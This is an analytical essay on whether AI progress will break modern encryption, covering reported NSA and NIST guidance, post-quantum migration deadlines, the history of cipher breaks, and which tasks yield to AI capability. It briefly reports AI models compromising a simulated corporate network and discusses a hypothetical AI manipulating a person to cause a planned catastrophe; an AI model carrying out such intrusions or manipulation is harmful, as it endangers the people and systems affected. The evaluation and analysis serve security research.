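The next discovery may be even harder for outsiders to assess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down cryptography research at the AI companies, and has proposed that future work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI oppose slowing legitimate research, arguing that adversaries could make the same discoveries. If the AI companies can't publish what they find, a lack of published attacks will be weaker evidence that a cipher is safe.

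### Which algorithms?

Valsorda thinks the weakened systems are probably 256-bit elliptic curves. These include Curve25519 and P-256, a NIST-approved curve that much of the internet uses. His main evidence is that the NSA's guidance lists algorithms operators should look for in their systems, and the list includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. The NSA also accepts P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where post-quantum signatures aren't ready. Valsorda infers that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would pose little threat without much better quantum hardware, and the agencies announced no progress in quantum hardware.

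Hurst isn't so sure, because the NSA was already recommending P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more. He would expect the new guidance to favour them whether or not anyone had found an attack. The developer Matthew Garrett similarly argued in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

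They are right that the list is weak evidence. But Valsorda also noticed that the NSA, which used to oppose hybrids, now allows one that combines ML-KEM with Curve25519. That hybrid is the most widely available way to start using ML-KEM, so allowing it is a sign that the agency is in a hurry. The change also makes sense even if Curve25519 is weak, because ML-KEM would still protect the connection.

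Other hints come from people who know more than they can publish, or have talked to someone who does. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers mean something different by "broken" than most people do.

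The best published attack on P-256 for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found a 2¹⁰⁰-step attack, but a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need 40,000 years to carry it out. The same machine could carry out a 2⁸⁰-step attack in two weeks. The public statements are compatible with either attack.

RSA seems less threatened by this discovery. Bellovin infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI hasn't made progress on factoring, or perhaps has even proved that factoring is hard. Hurst's objection applies here too, since the NSA already recommended these RSA keys. But an agency that knew of a fast factoring method would be very unlikely to recommend RSA for its own country's secrets, even temporarily. Prince's advice is consistent with this, because everyone needs to replace both systems anyway before large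 quantum computers arrive.

AI has recently provided evidence against an older suspicion about P-256. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the starting numbers that determine the standard US curves, without explaining where it got them, and some people suspected that it had chosen seeds that led to curves it could secretly break. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic announced on 16 October that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Human searchers had been following an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. It makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, but P-256 could still be weak, because choosing a curve at random doesn't protect against a weakness that all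 curves of its size share.

### Deadlines for replacing the old systems

Organizations had been planning to replace RSA and elliptic curves for years because of quantum computers. In October 2026 NIST set out its timetable in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will discourage RSA and elliptic curves at all key sizes after 2030, as Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, explains, and forbid them under its standards after 2035. The main dates in early December were:

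| Who | What they plan or have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Finish its migration | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Protect key exchange in their most important systems | 2030 |
| UK organizations with valuable data or critical systems | Finish the most important work | 1 January 2031 |
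| US federal agencies | Move signatures in their most important systems | 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves | After 2035 |

Reporters disagree about what President Trump ordered in June. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the president moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035 and that the earlier dates apply only to high-value and high-impact systems. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives separate federal milestones for key exchange and signatures, which fits Matishak and Martin's account better.

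Some of these dates will probably change soon. NIST said on 3 December that it was reassessing how long the old standards would remain adequate, and promised a more aggressive timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several more years. Britain's agency kept its 2031 date and still recommends a measured approach for most users and systems.

How urgent this is depends on how long a secret has to last. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to decrypt later. Bellovin points out that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind if someone can read his Amazon purchase history by then. Hurst recommends moving key exchange to a hybrid with ML-KEM now if today's messages must stay private for years, because upgrading next year won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

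Signatures are different, because a recording of an old signature is harmless once people have stopped relying on the scheme behind it. But anyone who can forge signatures today can impersonate a website or send out a malicious software update. Replacing a signature scheme is also slow, because each computer's owner has to remove the old scheme as well as add the new one. A computer that accepts both is still open to forgeries of the old kind.

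Governments have a poor record with changes like this. US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing the records that direct people to the right websites, and Hurst notes that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains almost seventeen years later. Soghoian worries about the opposite mistake, a panicked migration without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing for the year 2000. He cites the recent network failure at the US aviation authority to show how much disruption network changes can cause.

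Most people don't have to choose an algorithm, since their browser, phone and bank do it for them. Valsorda advises non-specialists to make sure they can update their devices.

### Secrets lost without codebreaking

An attacker who takes over a web server can read visitors' data once the server has decrypted it, so AI can expose secrets by finding flaws in software. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web, security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but nobody had planted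 a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

Flawed software can also produce bad keys for a sound cipher. America 2.0 describes how researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices in 2012, because the devices had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon security chips generated RSA keys in a way that made them practical to factor, including some with 2,048 bits. The owners of the affected smartcards needed new keys but could keep using RSA.

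## Whether today's ciphers would survive a century of research done in a few years

The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review before AI weakened it in July 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Cryptographers trust a cipher because people have tried for many years to break it and failed. A takeoff could add a century's worth of attempts in a few years, which makes it harder to expect both a takeoff and ciphers that stay secure.

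### The argument from compressed research

Spelled out, the challenge goes like this:

1. AI will soon do decades of research in a few years.
2. Codebreaking research will speed up along with the rest.
3. In the past, decades of codebreaking research weakened or broke many schemes.
4. Today's schemes are no better protected against new research than the old ones were.
5. People can't replace schemes as fast as AI will break them.
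6. A takeoff will therefore break much of the encryption that people rely on.

Anyone who predicts a takeoff already expects AI to speed up research in general, and there are good reasons to think codebreaking is no exception. AI Frontiers points out that an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, so AI companies can train models on codebreaking as they do on mathematics and programming. They can also weaken real ciphers to make exercises of increasing difficulty. An attack on six rounds of AES is progress towards an attack on seven, so researchers can tell when they are getting closer, even though a wrong key gives no hint of how close it is to the right one.

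The first tests suggest that AI can do cryptanalysis. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) introduced 191 codebreaking tasks, most based on schemes from four NIST competitions, and found that language models are increasingly able to do them.

Few people do this research now. AI Frontiers counts about 2,300 papers posted in 2025 to cryptography's main archive, and estimates that perhaps a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. If a branch has 300 researchers, a century of their work is 30,000 researcher-years. Ten thousand AI researchers, each as productive as one human researcher, would do that much work in three years.

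A century's work done in a few years would produce less than a century's progress, however, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Ajeya Cotra assumed that speeding up AI research by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour. If the same holds for codebreaking, 10,000 AI researchers would make only about 17 years' progress in those three years, and a century's progress would take about 330,000 of them. Codebreaking may need fewer experiments than AI research, so this could underestimate the progress they would make.

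People also have to check the results. Claude found its improved attack on seven-round AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. In *some notes about anthropics new results*, Matthew Green calls verification the bottleneck. The need for verification will slow academic cryptography more than it protects users, because a thief who has recovered a key doesn't need anyone to check the proof.

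Replacing a scheme is also slow. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If AI broke a public-key scheme every few years, public-key encryption could become useless in practice even if a secure scheme existed.

So the argument depends mostly on what the past record shows, and on whether today's schemes are similar.

### The forecast for RSA-129

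In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to readers of *Scientific American*. His column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person who could read it. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring a similar 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, even on an imaginary machine that did a billion multiplications of such numbers every second. Volunteers finished factoring the 129-digit number in April 1994, after about seven months of computing. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the decoded message, Atkins, Graff and colleagues report that about 600 people contributed time on more than 1,600 computers.

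Atkins and colleagues calculated that a newer method would have had a fair chance of finding the factors in two months on Rivest's imaginary machine. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than the forecast, on the same machine.

Part of this enormous factor comes from a poor forecast. Rivest may have miscounted the zeros, which would have made his estimate ten times too long, and he seems to have had a slow method in mind. Shortly afterwards the inventors published a rough formula based on a faster method, which gives about 20 years for the 129-digit number on the same machine.

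Odlyzko (2010), in *2048-bit RSA keys*, judged that better methods had helped factoring about as much as extra computing had in the two decades before 1995. In 1995, even his most conservative projection was that someone would factor a 768-bit number by about 2004. Nobody did until 2009, and he concluded that methods had hardly improved in the meantime.

Computers kept getting cheaper. *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article* reports that by 2015 Nat McHugh could factor the 129-digit number again in 47 minutes on eight rented processors. In *Progress in general purpose factoring*, AI Impacts found that the hardware used for record factorizations had grown ten-thousand-fold, but couldn't determine how much of the progress in factoring this growth explained.

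So one period of research transformed factoring, and the next 15 years changed little. A compressed century could contain several periods like the first, or none. A smaller advance might also be enough to break today's keys. In the exchange that Odlyzko joined, Samuel Neves pointed out that reducing one constant in the formula for the best method's running time from about 1.92 to 1.2 would make a 2,048-bit key roughly as easy to factor as a 768-bit one.

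### Which schemes failed, and why

| Scheme | Type | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Symmetric cipher | Standard from 1977; a purpose-built machine found a key in under three days in 1998 | Faster computers |
| RSA with a 129-digit key | Public-key | Published in 1977; volunteers factored it in 1994 | New ideas and more computers |
| MD5 | Hash function | Published in 1992; researchers produced two inputs with the same fingerprint in 2004 | New ideas |
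| SHA-1 | Hash function | Standard from 1995; researchers did the same in 2017 | New ideas, then a lot of computing |
| SIKE | Public-key | A NIST candidate from 2017; researchers broke it in 2022 | A new idea |
| AES | Symmetric cipher | Standard since 2001 | No practical attack on the full cipher |

DES had a 56-bit key, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. Researchers found shortcuts in the early 1990s, but these needed enormous amounts of encrypted data, so trying every key remained the practical threat. Banks kept using DES for decades by running it three times with a longer key. AES keys are at least 72 bits longer than DES keys, so AES users have little reason to fear that an attacker could try them all.

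The failures of MD5 and SHA-1 are more worrying, because these hash functions have little of the algebraic structure that makes public-key schemes vulnerable, yet they were broken mainly by new ideas. The attack on SHA-1 was about 100,000 times faster than brute force. But these attacks find any two files with the same fingerprint, which is much easier than finding a file to match a fingerprint chosen in advance. Nobody has a practical way to find such a match, even for MD5. The failures forced people to change how they sign documents and software, but they didn't show that one-way functions are easy to reverse.

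Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, notes that the attack on SIKE appeared only weeks after NIST chose it for the fourth round of its competition. In about ten minutes on a single processor core, the attack broke a version meant to be as strong as AES-128. It relied on a theorem in pure mathematics from 1997, which was by then 25 years old.

The HAWK attack also used known tools. Green thinks Claude simply applied them much more thoroughly than anyone had before. We should expect more breaks like these if AI systems can read the whole literature and follow every lead.

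Long survival doesn't guarantee that a public-key scheme is secure. McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, had withstood attacks for nearly 50 years. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack that, by preliminary estimates, can find a key with less computation than NIST's security threshold requires.

Bernstein also counted how many of the 69 schemes in the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition had failed by November 2023. He called a scheme broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128:

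| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Those that survived the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Those that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Researchers had demonstrated working attacks on 20 of the 33. Surviving a round of public review was a good sign, but NIST's selection did worse than a random choice of survivors would have on average. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes that were less secure, or that its choices attracted more attacks. The second explanation would support the compressed-research argument, because it means more effort leads to more breaks. The numbers are small, though, and the failures weren't independent, since four of the ten shared the same kind of mathematics and were broken together.

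New symmetric ciphers also fail often. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on the 15 candidates in the competition that produced AES, that about a third are broken within a year. Banks use AES, which survived, so its record since 2001 is a better guide to their safety than the failure rate of new ciphers.

Lattice-based ciphers have lost security gradually rather than all at once. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on Bernstein's blog, describes a 2010 proposal that used 256-dimensional lattices and was supposed to need about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many later papers each removed a few bits of that security, and attacks became faster again in October and December 2025. Designers have responded with larger lattices. A century of compressed research might bring much more of this gradual loss, which larger keys can offset, or a sudden failure like SIKE's, which larger keys can't fix.

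The record therefore supports the argument about new public-key schemes and, to a lesser extent, established ones, but not about AES with long keys.

### Effort and existence

The argument leaves out that in all these breaks, there was a fast method to find. More research improves the chance of discovering such a method if one exists, but it can't create one.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a feasible method for breaking some cipher exists. If researchers would have a 10% chance of finding it, the chance of a break is

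0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Now suppose a takeoff raises their chance of finding it to 90%. The chance of a break rises to

0.10 × 0.90 = 9%.

Even a perfect search couldn't raise it above 10%.

A ninefold increase in risk is serious if the cipher protects a country's payment system. But a failed search would also be much more informative. A method could exist and still escape the better search with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, and the search fails 91% of the time in total. By Bayes's rule, after a failure the chance that a method exists is

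0.01 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.1%.

After a failure of the weaker search, it would still be about 9%.

The results depend heavily on the starting assumption:

| Chance that a method exists | Chance of a break, weaker search | Chance of a break, better search | Chance that a method exists if the better search fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

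The last row resembles a model that Bernstein mentions, in which every cipher is breakable and the chance of finding a break approaches 100% as people search longer. He doubts that anyone could test this model, because its defenders can always explain an unbroken cipher by saying that nobody has searched long enough.

Two people might agree that there is a 10% chance that a method of breaking a cipher exists, but disagree about whether researchers would find it. One expects AI to stall and puts the chance of discovery at 10% if a method exists, while the other expects a takeoff and puts it at 90%. Their estimates of a break then differ by a factor of nine. If AI research speeds up enormously, the first person has to raise the chance of discovery, and both estimates end up close to 10%. A faster takeoff wouldn't have brought them together if they had disagreed about whether a method exists.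 As research effort grows, predictions about ciphers depend less on how capable AI is and more on whether there is a method to find.

Whether a method is feasible depends on the available computing power. Trying every key was always a way to break DES, and it became feasible when computers got fast enough. A takeoff that produced far more hardware could make other slow methods feasible too, so the 10% could rise, although longer keys would bring it back down.

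The other complication is that the world uses many schemes. With ten independent schemes like the one in the example, the chance that at least one breaks rises from about 10% with the weaker search to 61% with the better one, although on average nine of the ten would still survive. Someone can therefore expect a takeoff to break something important and also expect most ciphers to hold. But real schemes aren't independent, and many share the same mathematics, so several may fail together.

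### Measures that make sense on either view

People who disagree about the chance that fast methods exist can still agree on what to do. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that US, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies wanted a faster move to the new standards. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly.

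An organization has to know where it uses an algorithm before it can replace it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026) reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to inventory the cryptography they depend on. After that, the most useful improvement may be software that lets engineers replace one algorithm with another in weeks. Such software would weaken the compressed-research argument, because a broken scheme does much less damage if people can drop it before attackers exploit the break.

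Larger keys help against gradual progress. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its intended strength but would also remove much of the scheme's appeal, which was its efficiency. Symmetric ciphers can use longer keys with little overhead.

Hybrids help against sudden failures. If each of the two schemes has an independent 9% chance of breaking, the chance that both break is about 0.8%. *Understanding lattice risks* compares keeping elliptic curves alongside lattice encryption to wearing a seatbelt. That post dates from June, before AI companies reported weaknesses in December. If those weaknesses affect elliptic curves, a hybrid offers less protection than it seemed to, though it could still help against attackers who don't know about them.

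AI can also help defenders. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), a discussion on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, Thomas Braun suggested that if AI could break human-designed ciphers, people could ask it to design ciphers that only brute force could break. Anthropic likewise hopes that AI will help design the next generation of cryptographic schemes.

AI-written security proofs could help in two ways. One type of proof shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. Such proofs often leave a gap, and *Understanding lattice risks* says the one for ML-KEM allows the scheme to be many bits weaker than the underlying problem. AI might narrow the gap, but someone could still find a fast way to solve the problem itself. The other type shows that a program does what its designers intended. AI would have plenty to check here. ML-KEM's reference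 software needed three rounds of emergency fixes because its running time could leak secrets.

The most cautious proposal is to prepare for Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's world without public-key encryption. AI Frontiers suggests building a system now in which trusted companies would supply keys to people who have never met. If making a key required any three of five companies to cooperate, no single company could read the messages, and basing the companies in different countries would make it harder for any one government to coerce them. The system would be unnecessary if public-key encryption survives, and it would protect privacy less well than today's encryption, which requires no such trust.

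### Who accepts which prediction

Few people have stated a position on both predictions in full, and several accept one only with qualifications:

| Who | On AI | On ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns against assuming that AI's codebreaking abilities will level off | Recommends the post-quantum standards, with less long-term confidence in structured lattices |
| Gwern | Complexity theory doesn't stop AI from becoming very powerful | Guessing an AES key is out of reach, but the mathematics is rarely what decides whether a system is secure |
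| Green | Sees no evidence of a ceiling, but says AI isn't superintelligent yet | Symmetric ciphers are robust; public-key schemes are less certain |
| AI Frontiers | AI may become far better at mathematics than people | Public-key encryption may fail; symmetric encryption probably won't |
| Fortnow | AI already delivers many of the benefits of P = NP | P ≠ NP, and cryptography has survived so far |
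| Keith Adams | Rejects the case for extreme measures against superintelligence | Hard problems will protect well-made ciphers |

Anthropic comes closest to accepting both predictions. It told investors in November that it expects AI to speed up its progress enough to meet its own safety threshold. It is also moving its systems to ciphers it expects to last. Gwern's position is also compatible with both predictions.

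Adams accepts the prediction that ciphers will remain secure, but not the forecast of a takeoff. In his Pebblebed article, he writes that serious people are "(mostly) not worried" that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. He argues that the same kind of computational hardness will limit AI everywhere else, but the strength of ciphers is not evidence for that.

AI Frontiers is the most pessimistic about public-key encryption. It gives AI "a real shot" at showing that every such scheme is breakable, but does not extend this prediction to symmetric ciphers. It quotes Bruce Schneier, who can imagine aliens with mathematics advanced enough to break public-key cryptography but finds the same future "unimaginable" for symmetric ciphers, because designers can easily make them messier and lengthen their keys.

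Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity, accepts that AI will solve many hard problems without committing himself to a takeoff.

None of these people rejects both predictions, but someone could do so without contradiction. AI progress might stall and ciphers might still fail, since people broke MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE without a takeoff.

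## How to tell tasks that yield to capability from tasks that stay hard

Keith Adams expects the kind of hardness that protects ciphers to limit AI everywhere else too. He is more likely to be right about a task if it closely resembles breaking a cipher, and seven questions help to judge the resemblance.

### Seven questions to ask

1. Does partial success count? A programmer who fixes eight bugs out of ten has done something useful. Someone guessing a key gets nothing until the guess is exactly right.
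2. Who chooses the instance, and can an opponent make it harder cheaply? Nobody lays out a city to frustrate delivery drivers, whereas a cipher's users pick a random key and can lengthen it at little cost. A chess player also tries to make things difficult, but has to think well to do it.
3. Will an approximate answer do? A bridge that is 1% heavier than necessary still stands.
4. Can the solver reach the goal by another route? A spy who can photograph the screen doesn't need the key.
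5. Is the needed information available at all? No amount of thought recovers a letter that burned before anyone read it.
6. Must something slow happen in the physical world? Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however clever the builder is.
7. Is the difficulty proved, conjectured or only customary? A theorem binds every solver, but a conjecture may be false. Often the only evidence is that people have always found the task hard.

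Ease of checking matters a great deal for training AI, but it is not on the list. The AI researcher Jason Wei predicts in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He thinks training works best when right answers are objective and checks are fast, reliable, and easy to run in bulk, and produce a graded score. A search for an AES key meets all of these conditions except the graded score.

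More capability also adds nothing where people already do a task perfectly. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts tic-tac-toe, which most children learn to play without losing, with chess, which machines learned to play much better than the best people. Its third example is pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path for long.

### Chaos and the weather

In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked what will be in short supply once intelligence is plentiful. He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the limits he identified, none of which depends on P versus NP: slow experiments, missing data, the complexity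 of some systems, people, and the laws of physics.

The weather is complex in a way that mathematicians call chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100 times its starting size. It then lasts for

2 × log₂(100) ≈ 13 days.

If better instruments make the starting error a thousand times smaller, the error needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size, because a thousand is about 2¹⁰. The forecast then lasts about 20 days longer.

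| Starting measurements | How long the forecast lasts |
|---|---|
| As now | 13 days |
| 10 times better | 20 days |
| 1,000 times better | 33 days |
| A million times better | 53 days |
| A billion times better | 73 days |

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this limits how well any intelligence can predict, because it can never remove all uncertainty. Pinball reaches that limit quickly. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become about as wide as a disk.

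The table is too optimistic for the real atmosphere, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. In a made-up example where the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to the forecast and each further one adds half as much as the last, no number of improvements would add more than ten days in total. Meteorologists have long believed that a similar effect limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

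Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, seemed to show that the limit was much further off. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the AI model GraphCast reproduced the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced errors ten days ahead by 86% on average, and the longest runs kept some skill for 33 days. A forecaster can't do this, since it requires knowing the weather in advance, but the result suggested that starting conditions good enough for such long forecasts exist.

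Vonich and Hakim weakened that conclusion in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). Adjusting GraphCast itself and leaving the starting conditions alone reduced errors over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting conditions. The original adjustments may therefore have been compensating for flaws in GraphCast, or just fitting the weather that happened to follow. The researchers are now unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

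AI models already rival the best physics-based weather forecasts for up to two weeks, but they haven't overcome chaos. Tiny errors still grow explosively in the real atmosphere, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models fail to reproduce that growth because their training data leave out small, fast motions of the air. The models learn the average effect of those motions, which helps them forecast large weather systems. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models also fail to reproduce the error growth.

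A forecaster can do slightly better than chance a month ahead by answering a less specific question. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a place's weekly average three or four weeks ahead would fall into each of five bands, such as coldest to warmest. On their scale, 0 is no better than historical averages and 1 is perfect. The European weather centre's AI system averaged 0.03 in 2025, and correcting its recurring errors doubled that. An entry that applied the same correction method to other forecasts beat 34 other teams in a real-time competition. Such small gains could help a power company that makes many similar decisions, but not someone making a single decision, such as whether to hold a wedding outdoors.

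### Missing information

Suppose one of 1,000 bottles of milk is contaminated, and a laboratory test can detect the contamination even in a mixture. Testing bottles one at a time could take 999 tests. The laboratory could instead mix samples from half the bottles, test the mixture to find out which half contains the bad bottle, and repeat with that half until one bottle remains. This takes at most ten tests.

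No intelligence could guarantee finding the bottle in nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, too few to tell 1,000 bottles apart. Good reasoning cuts the number of tests from 999 to ten, but it can't go lower without more information. If the dairy's records show that the fault came from a machine that filled only 16 of the bottles, four tests are enough. A capable AI could find clues like this in records that nobody has had time to read.

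Sometimes the information exists but some observers can't get it. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Gwern notes that a coin toss is unpredictable to most people, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to predict it. A capable AI could help design better instruments for problems like this, but no instrument would help against a one-time pad.

### Experiments that take time

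People can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, as another commenter on the pinball post pointed out, but they may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. An AI that did the design in a minute would shorten the whole process by less than 1%.

AI could save much more time by choosing better drug candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten works, and each trial must follow patients for five years. A company that tests candidates one after another needs 50 years on average to find a drug that works. If AI raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to ten years. The company could also test ten of the original candidates at once, at ten times the cost of a single trial, with a 65% chance that at least one works.

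None of this shortens a five-year trial. To do that, researchers need something they can measure sooner, such as a blood test at six months that predicts who will be alive at five years. Checking that the test predicts survival takes data on patients followed for the full five years. Old medical records might already contain that data, in which case better reasoning would save a lot of time.

Trials also need enough patients. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95% chance. An AI might suspect the side effect from the drug's chemistry, but the smaller trial would probably contain no evidence of it.

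A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, expected human-like robots to speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. That seems plausible where manual work is the slow part, as in much laboratory chemistry, but robots can't make patients recover or relapse any faster.

### Controlling what you can't predict

Professional pinball players get around the unpredictable bounces by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. According to Gwern, the best can keep a ball in play for days, until they tire. He concluded that the argument from chaos confuses prediction with control. He has also quoted a remark that the historian George Dyson attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

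Here is why control can be so much easier. Suppose again that an error doubles every two days, but now an operator can measure the system and correct it once a day. Between corrections, the error grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If each correction removes 30% of the error, the daily change is

1.41 × 0.70 ≈ 0.99,

so the error never builds up. The operator can keep this going for years without ever forecasting more than a day ahead.

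Gwern noted that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. Experimental fusion reactors use very fast but not very smart control systems to hold a chaotic plasma in place. An upright pendulum, which would normally fall over, stays up without any prediction if its base vibrates quickly enough.

But controlling a system requires a way to act on it that is strong and fast enough. People can seed clouds, but nobody can yet push a hurricane off course, and AI Impacts points out that controlling the weather would require daily adjustments. Gwern answers that people can limit the damage in other ways, such as by ending the tax and insurance policies that encourage building houses on exposed coasts.

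Control also affects only future events. An agent can't influence a key that somebody chose last year, but if it secretly controls the machine that generates next year's keys, it won't have to guess them.

Chaos rules out some stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe exactly as the AI planned. No agent could predict such a chain. But a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a capable system would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, notes that the argument from chaos would seem to show that people can't make plans either.

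### Eight tasks compared

| Task | Partial success counts? | Can an opponent cheaply make it harder? | Approximate answer enough? | Another route? | Information available? | Slow physical step? | Basis for the difficulty | What more capability should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Yes | Rarely | Often | Many | Mostly | Rarely | Custom | A lot |
| Designing a better AI system | Yes | No | Yes | Many | Partly; needs experiments | Training runs, building chips | Custom | A lot, at an uncertain pace |
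| Proving a famous conjecture | Sometimes (lemmas) | No | No | Other proofs | Yes | No | Custom | A lot, if a findable proof exists |
| Forecasting weather a month ahead | Yes | No | Yes | Preparing for several outcomes | Very little | Taking measurements | Theory and experiment | A little |
| Guessing a 256-bit key | No | Yes | No | Theft | Usually, in principle | No | Counting, if no shortcut exists | Nothing by guessing alone |
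| Factoring a large number chosen to be hard | No | Yes, at some cost | No | Theft, for a key | Yes | No | Conjecture | Nothing or everything |
| Completing a drug trial | Yes | No | Yes | Earlier signs of success | Only after patients respond | Yes | Biology and safety rules | Fewer failures, some time saved |
| Beating the stock market | Yes | Yes, by copying | Yes | Other investments | Partly | Waiting for news | Competition | An edge while rivals lag |

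The answers for software and key-guessing are nearly opposite, so the strength of a cipher is poor evidence about how well AI will program. For designing AI, most of the answers are favourable, but the pace of progress depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how long experiments take.

The answers also depend on how the task is defined. Forecasting the weather in Paris a month ahead is close to hopeless if it means naming the rainy days, but feasible, though with little skill, if it means giving the odds of a wet week. Completing a given drug trial is slow, but finding a treatment might not be if an existing drug works and doctors' records already contain the evidence.

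### Awkward cases

Today's AI models learned to forecast weather from about 40 years of past data, without simulating the physics. This approach was thought to be hopeless because one estimate held that it would need about 10³⁰ years of records, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

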